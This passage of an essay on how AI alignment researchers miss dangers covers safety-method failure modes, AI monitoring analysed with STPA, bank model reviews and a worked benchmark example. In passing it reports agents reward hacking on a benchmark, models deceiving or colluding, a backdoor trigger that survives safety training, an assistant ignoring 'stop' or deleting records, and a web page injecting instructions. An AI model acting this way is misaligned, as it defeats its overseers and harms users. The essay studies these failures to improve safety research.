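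Standard safety tests are badly suited to finding reliance on a chatbot. They usually score one reply at a time, and every reply may be kind and accurate even if the user has stopped seeing friends. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI, and describes a case in which the harm came from the design of the interaction and tests of single outputs could not detect it. It also cautions that sudden, newsworthy events are more likely to be reported than harms that build up slowly in private. Reliance on a chatbot usually develops slowly and privately, so incident counts probably understate it.

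### Risks that developers and researchers mention

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison that doesn't depend on choosing a few famous failures. It compares the risks that developers mention in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with a large collection of risks from academic research and a database of AI incidents, which consists mostly of news reports. The table shows how much of each source concerns three kinds of risk.

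| Risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and their models' technical limits, which they can measure without watching anyone use the models. They rarely mentioned what people might do with a model or how it might affect its users. This fits the idea that people notice what their methods measure. But most developers had copied their text from elsewhere or left a template blank, so the figures partly reflect what a few of them wrote. Rao and colleagues also did not record anyone's field of study. Researchers mentioned overreliance more often than it appeared in the news, which may mean researchers worried too much about it or reporters seldom hear about it.

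### Warnings that practitioners dismissed

Formal theory also produced warnings that experienced engineers were slow to accept. Amodei and colleagues anticipated the objection that each case of reward hacking is just an incompetent designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing a better objective next time. They answered that the same general causes kept producing bad objectives in very different systems.

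Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar objection in a 2019 online debate about machines that resist being switched off. He argued that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. LeCun helped to invent modern machine learning and knows its mathematics, so his dismissal can't be explained by a failure to follow the argument. Field's survey found that researchers who didn't know the safety vocabulary worried less, but people can also understand a formal warning and judge that engineers will deal with it.

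For simple systems, that judgement was often right. Amodei and colleagues accepted that designers could usually correct such faults as they went along. The judgement looks weaker now, because the companies whose agents cheated in *BAITBENCH* knew about reward hacking and had good reason to prevent it, but had no reliable way to do so.

Dismissing a warning isn't always a mistake, however. A fair record of formal theory would have to include any of its warnings that turn out to be wrong, and nobody can yet score predictions about events that haven't happened, such as gradual disempowerment or a machine that seizes power to protect its goals.

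### Limits of the mathematics or limits of testing

The failures that researchers missed match gaps in their tests more closely than gaps in their mathematics. A standard test gives one model one task and scores one answer. To find emergent misalignment, researchers had to ask a model about subjects unrelated to its training. Cheating spread only when agents could see one another's work, and reliance on a chatbot develops over weeks. Probability theory and models of contagion could describe the first two failures, and mathematical training did not stop Weizenbaum from noticing reliance on chatbots.

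But the mathematics may have influenced how researchers designed their tests. Statistical learning adds up errors over separate examples, and a benchmark that marks separate answers has the same structure. Researchers who have spent years reducing an average error may find it natural to test a model the same way. If so, their formal training could keep them from noticing a danger even though their framework has a term for it. Vaid's work offers some support for this, because a theory about groups of people led to experiments on groups of agents.

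Some of the missing tests may not have been run because of their cost rather than researchers' training. Following 1,000 people for a month costs far more than running a benchmark, and the researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed knew this well. Cost doesn't explain why emergent misalignment went unnoticed, since anyone who had trained a model on bad code could have asked it a few questions about something else at almost no cost. Apparently hardly anyone thought to try, but there is no evidence in the record that people with less mathematical training would have thought of it sooner.

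## Checks researchers can run on their own frameworks

A good self-check would prompt researchers to ask the kind of simple question that could have revealed emergent misalignment sooner. Most candidate checks come from other fields, and no published trial appears to have tested any of them on alignment researchers. The existing evidence is mostly about whether a check changes what people write down or how confident they feel, which is easier to measure than whether it prevents a failure.

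### Negating assumptions and counting surprises

In the simplest check, a researcher lists every assumption in a model, including those implied by its notation. A sum over separate test questions, for example, implies that no answer affects the next question. For each assumption, she describes an ordinary situation in which it is false and asks what could go wrong there without lowering the system's score. Finally, she checks whether any term in the framework could express that failure, which tells her whether she has found omission or neglect.

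Demski and Garrabrant found four research problems by examining AIXI's assumptions in much this way. Researchers can draw the first assumptions to examine from Andrus and colleagues' list of abstraction traps. Using Agre's critical technical practice, they can also look for the practical problems that a mistaken assumption should cause.

Some experimental evidence supports the negating step. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students tended to find fault with the study they disagreed with, and telling them to be unbiased made little difference. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. In his earlier water-jar experiments,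 Luchins had some volunteers write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems. This vaguer warning helped some of them but not all.

The students in the 1984 experiment had both studies in front of them, though. A researcher can't negate an assumption that she hasn't noticed.

Surprising results can expose assumptions that nobody listed. Before an experiment, each researcher can write down the results they expect, with probabilities. Afterwards, they count how many results they had thought unlikely and how many nobody had mentioned. A result that someone listed as unlikely may just reflect a poor estimate, but one that nobody mentioned is a sign that the group overlooked something.

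If someone makes ten predictions and gives each a 90% chance of being right, about one should fail. If the predictions are independent, the chance that five or more fail is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{10-k}\approx 0.0016$$

Five failures therefore suggest that the forecaster is overconfident, or that one mistaken assumption lay behind several of the predictions.

Writing the predictions down matters because people misremember them. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

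Medical trials provide some evidence that advance records change what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large US government-funded trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other practices also changed in that time, and the comparison is about honest reporting rather than blind spots. The survey by Betley and colleagues came closer to testing for blind spots, but it listed the real results, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have thought of them unprompted.

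### Imagining that the project has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for project teams. Before the work begins, the leader announces that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have listed them all. The team uses the list to strengthen its plan.

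A premortem mainly addresses neglect, because it prompts people to look for problems they could already have described. It may also reduce disregard, since people can raise private doubts without seeming disloyal. But managers can hear a doubt and go ahead anyway, as they did the night before the Challenger launch.

In a 1989 study of "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already happened, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events. They varied whether each event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People wrote longer explanations, with a larger share of specific incidents, when the event was certain. Placing it in the past made little difference by itself. Klein cited the study in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review* and wrote that prospective hindsight made people 30%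 better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the study did not measure whether the reasons were correct.

The exercise therefore seems to be useful because it treats the failure as certain. But a longer list of reasons may not include the right one. An engineer who thought only about static loads could list twenty ways for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to fail under traffic without mentioning that its deck might twist in the wind.

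In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident, and the experiment couldn't show whether the plan would have worked.

### Tracing who controls what

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four steps:

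1. List the losses to avoid, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask how it could cause harm if it is missing, if somebody takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. Work out what could make each of these things happen.

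Suppose an AI agent updates a hospital's software, a second AI monitors it, and an engineer can switch the agent off. The engineer might fail to do so because the monitor's summary leaves out the suspicious step. She might act too late because the summary arrives only once an hour. She might also switch the agent off halfway through an update and leave the hospital with broken software. A test of the agent alone would reveal none of these problems, and the last comes from using the safety measure.

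STPA can find omissions because its diagram includes people and organisations that a model of one AI leaves out. It also reduces neglect by making the team ask the same questions about every action. It does little about disregard, although a team can list a manager's deadline among the causes of an unsafe action.

In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument for monitoring an AI agent. He concluded that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, but this was a demonstration, not a comparison between teams. Comparisons in other industries have had mixed results. By Leveson's account, the Electric Power Research Institute had analysts apply several methods to the same nuclear plant design, and only STPA found a scenario that, unknown to the analysts, had already occurred at a real plant. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues analyzed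 a vehicle collision avoidance system with both STPA and an older method that examines a system part by part. The two methods found mostly the same kinds of hazard, though STPA found more software errors and the older method found more component failures.

### When safety methods fail together

AI developers often use several safety methods at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that its value depends on whether the methods fail under the same conditions. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, that happens 10% of the time, and using ten methods is no safer than using one.

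Most real cases will be somewhere in between. Suppose that a shared condition, which occurs with probability *c*, defeats every method. Otherwise each of *n* methods fails independently with probability *q*:

$$P(\text{all fail})=c+(1-c)\,q^{\,n}$$

If each method fails 10% of the time, and a shared condition that makes them all fail occurs 1% of the time, then *c*, the probability of that condition, is 0.01, and *q*, each method's failure rate without it, is about 0.091. Two methods fail together 1.8% of the time, three methods 1.1%, and ten methods 1.0%. Adding a fourth method therefore helps little unless it still works under the shared condition. Researchers who overlook the shared condition make a mistake similar to the one rating agencies made with mortgage pools, when they underestimated how many loans could default together.

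A team can draw a grid with its safety methods as rows and possible failure conditions as columns, mark which methods each condition would defeat, and look for columns where every method fails. This mainly addresses neglect. Somebody usually knows about each weakness, but specialists in one method have little reason to compare its weaknesses with those of other methods.

Dung and Mai filled in such a grid for seven methods and seven conditions:

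- developers are unwilling to bear the cost of safety
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps
- models learn to deceive early in training
- AI systems collude
- something triggers emergent misalignment
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it
- models generalise badly from their alignment training.

The table shows how many of the seven would defeat each method, according to their grid.

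| Method | How it works | Would defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
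| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

The first three methods take the fewest resources to use, and the same five conditions would make all of them fail, so combining them may provide much less protection than it appears to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because bad generalisation is the only condition that would clearly make both fail. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

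These entries are judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory, and some are inconsistent. In the grid, they indicate that deception and collusion would not defeat iterated amplification, but in the accompanying text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting both would raise its total from two failure modes to four, and they recommend it partly because it has so few.

A better test would apply several methods to the same problem and count how often they fail together. Dung and Mai cite one such result, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks could all fail to remove it.

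One of the seven conditions, unwillingness to bear the cost of safety, is a form of disregard. The grid can record it, but more careful analysis won't make developers bear that cost.

### Independent reviewers in banks

Researchers can carry out all of these checks on their own work. After the 2008 crisis, US regulators wanted banks to have somebody else examine their models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for "effective challenge" by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

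The guidance divides a review into three parts. Reviewers examine the model's theory and main assumptions and compare them with alternatives. They monitor the model in use, in case the market or the bank's products change. They compare its forecasts with what happened in a period that the developers did not use to build it. If the forecasts are wrong, they ask whether the model leaves out something important. The reviewers should have no stake in the model passing, and the bank should reject the model if its faults are too serious to fix within its framework.

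Few other checks address omission, neglect and disregard together. Comparing theories can expose an omission, testing forecasts can correct neglect, and the power to reject a model makes it harder for managers to disregard a problem. The guidance also told banks to look for assumptions that several of their models share. It warned that a model's agreement with a benchmark can give false comfort, which matters when everybody uses much the same formula.

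No study appears to show how much money this kind of review has saved, and it failed in one well-known case. In early 2012, less than a year after regulators issued the guidance, JPMorgan was building up the huge credit derivatives positions known as the "London whale" trades. One of its risk measures projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion. ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks* reports that a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The trades eventually lost more than $6 billion. The model had worked, but the manager who saw its result disregarded it.

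Another JPMorgan model had passed an independent review despite a serious error. The bank's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. Traders had wanted a new model because the old one made their positions look too risky, and the reviewers approved the new one quickly. According to *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, the unit's risk measures were central to its efforts to reduce the capital it had to hold.

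In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the warning about shared assumptions, but says that supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it recognises that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it.

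The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, though the regulators said they would ask for information about how banks use them (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "super intelligence" (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the term covers ordinary AI, and that the framework helps examiners decide what to look at but doesn't set expectations for banks. Supervision has also narrowed in general, with the OCC and FDIC telling examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026). An AI company that wants to copy the banks' system would therefore find the stricter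 version in the withdrawn guidance.

### Outside disciplines and a proposed code

Reviewers who learned the same framework as the developers may share their blind spots. Several programmes therefore bring people from other fields into alignment. The PIBBSS fellowship, which began in 2022, has paired researchers who study complex biological and social systems with alignment mentors. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million for research in fields including economics, cognitive science and complexity theory.

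These programmes mainly address omission, because a newcomer may bring a term the framework lacks. They can also correct neglect, as when Vaid used social psychology to study how cheating spreads between AI agents. No programme appears to have published a comparison showing that its participants notice dangers other alignment researchers miss.

The best related evidence comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 of its contests and found that people were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. This supports Kahn's suggestion that an outsider may see a solution first. But the companies had already identified the problems, and the outsiders entered only the contests they thought they could win. An outsider who joins an alignment project may have to find a problem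 that nobody has described.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code that would turn several of these checks into duties. Researchers would preregister their plans, report failures, have someone independent try to disprove each major safety claim, and keep a register of what they don't know. Researchers doing exploratory work would only need to label their guesses, record their main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims a company uses to justify releasing a system would have to meet all eight of the code's principles.

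In a pilot, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that do could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, but that is much easier than keeping an organised register of assumptions and possible failures. Navaie also scored eight influential papers, and all got zero for such a register. The published averages for independent verification are between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups, although Navaie writes that they were near zero in every group. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with 83% of the original scores. This suggests that people can apply the code fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the code improves research, and Navaie says that it is not yet "a validated intervention".

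The code addresses neglect better than omission because its duties mostly concern whether a claim has enough support. A paper that considers only one AI and one owner could therefore earn full marks. The eighth principle might have prevented this. In Navaie's first list, it includes devil's advocates and audits by people from other disciplines, but in the scoring guide it covers how clearly a paper explains which decisions its results can support and no longer includes the audits.

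The code could reduce disregard if journals or funders enforced it. Navaie expects few companies to adopt it alone, because they would bear costs that their competitors avoid. Navaie also suggests that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on trying to refute prominent claims.

### Checking an instruction-following benchmark

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 instructions, such as "Summarise this report in French in under 100 words". Each goes to one assistant in a new conversation, and another AI marks the reply. If *xᵢ* is an instruction, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the reply, and *g* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is

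$$S=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} g\big(x_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

An assistant scores 96%, and its developers are pleased. The table shows what each check might turn up.

| Check | What it turns up | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Negating assumptions | If the user is not the only one giving instructions, a web page could tell the assistant to send private files to a stranger | Omission |
| Recording predictions | The team expects about 96% late in a long conversation as well, but the assistant scores 70% | Neglect |
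| Premortem | The company withdrew the assistant because it deleted a customer's records after a badly worded request | Neglect |
| STPA | The user says "stop", but the assistant finishes sending a batch of emails first, and the score has no term for timing | Omission |
| Shared failure modes | The AI that marks the benchmark also supplied the reward in training, so its mistakes affect both | Neglect |
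| Independent validation | Reviewers re-mark 200 passes by hand and find that ten should have failed | Neglect |
| Another discipline | A nurse explains that hospital staff must question an unsafe order, whereas the benchmark would mark the question as a failure | Omission |
| Navaie's code | The company advertises that the assistant "follows instructions reliably", but it has tested only single requests | Neglect |

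Some of these findings change how to read the score. If ten in 200 passes, or 5%, are mistakes, the true score is nearer 0.96 × 0.95 = 91%, assuming the failures were marked correctly. Dropping the assumption that each instruction stands alone matters for long tasks, because an assistant that follows each instruction 96% of the time, with independent errors, will follow 20 in a row only 0.96²⁰ = 44% of the time. Dropping the assumption that there is only one assistant leads the team to the case of the ten faithful AIs, which could all score 100% on this benchmark while ruining the shared resource.

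Researchers can't tell from these checks which problem to fix first, and a small team could spend a year on this list. If the company read the list and kept advertising 96% because customers compare assistants by that number, it would be disregarding known problems. Only reviewers with the power to stop the advertisement could then do much about it.

The example may make the checks look better than they are, because every failure in the table is of a known kind. It can't show that the checks would have uncovered an unfamiliar one.

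### Wentworth's case for stronger technical skills

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field needs more technical ability. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth argues that they work on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

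Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, produces small results and gets more funding. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something but can't easily measure whether it matters. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, even if nobody has a blind spot. AI companies may select ideas in a similar way, by adopting whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing.

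The second explanation is closer to neglect. Carol briefly notices the hard part of her problem, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She then justifies this, often by adding an assumption that makes the problem solvable. If Wentworth is right, asking Carol to list her assumptions won't help much, because she will defend the one she needs.

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who can see a way to begin on the hard problems. Wentworth puts the necessary skill at roughly the level of a physics PhD, though the degree itself doesn't matter and Wentworth has only an undergraduate one. On this view, a PhD in machine learning usually isn't comparable, and short training courses can't replace years of technical study. The recruits should form a mostly separate community, like the one that gathered at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, so that they reward one another for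 progress on those problems.

Some evidence from earlier sections fits this. The most skilled chess players were the most likely to escape the familiar solution, and formally trained researchers found many of the gaps in their own theories. Funders' choices could also explain why researchers neglect a problem that their mathematics can express.

But Wentworth assumes that most of the field is searching in the wrong place, and links to arguments elsewhere. The evidence about physicists comes from personal experience, with no comparison group. Wentworth also says that people who avoid a hard problem will always find a rationalisation. This makes the diagnosis hard to disprove, because a researcher with a good reason for her choice would also defend it. Some important discoveries, such as emergent misalignment and the spread of cheating between agents, needed no exceptional mathematics.

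Physicists would need funding too, so the selection that favoured Bob could favour whichever problems physicists find easy. A separate community would have fewer outsiders to point this out. Alignment may need both Wentworth's recruits and social scientists, but money spent on one group can't go to the other.

### What the checks cost

The most obvious drawback of learning a second discipline is that it leaves a researcher less time for the first. The researcher may end up knowing too little about either to find a subtle error. Narrow attention also helps make experts such as fingerprint analysts good at their jobs. Dividing the work between specialists avoids some of these problems, provided they talk to each other, which the rating agencies' two groups rarely did.

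Consultation can also become a formality. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking, while people who heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with more arguments for their existing view. An organisation that assigns someone to object may therefore become more confident without learning anything. Navaie worries about similar box-ticking and proposes random audits, in which a lottery decides which safety claims someone else must verify. Audits would make it riskier to fake a check, but they wouldn't ensure that anyone takes the results seriously.

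Critics have interests and blind spots too. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that the people who use a bank's model rarely challenge a result that benefits them and tend to examine only the parts that affect their own pay or performance. A social scientist who reviews an AI system may likewise look for harms that social scientists study. The formula for safety methods also applies to reviewers. If they all share a blind spot, the chance of missing a danger is at least the chance that it falls within that blind spot, no matter how many reviewers there are.
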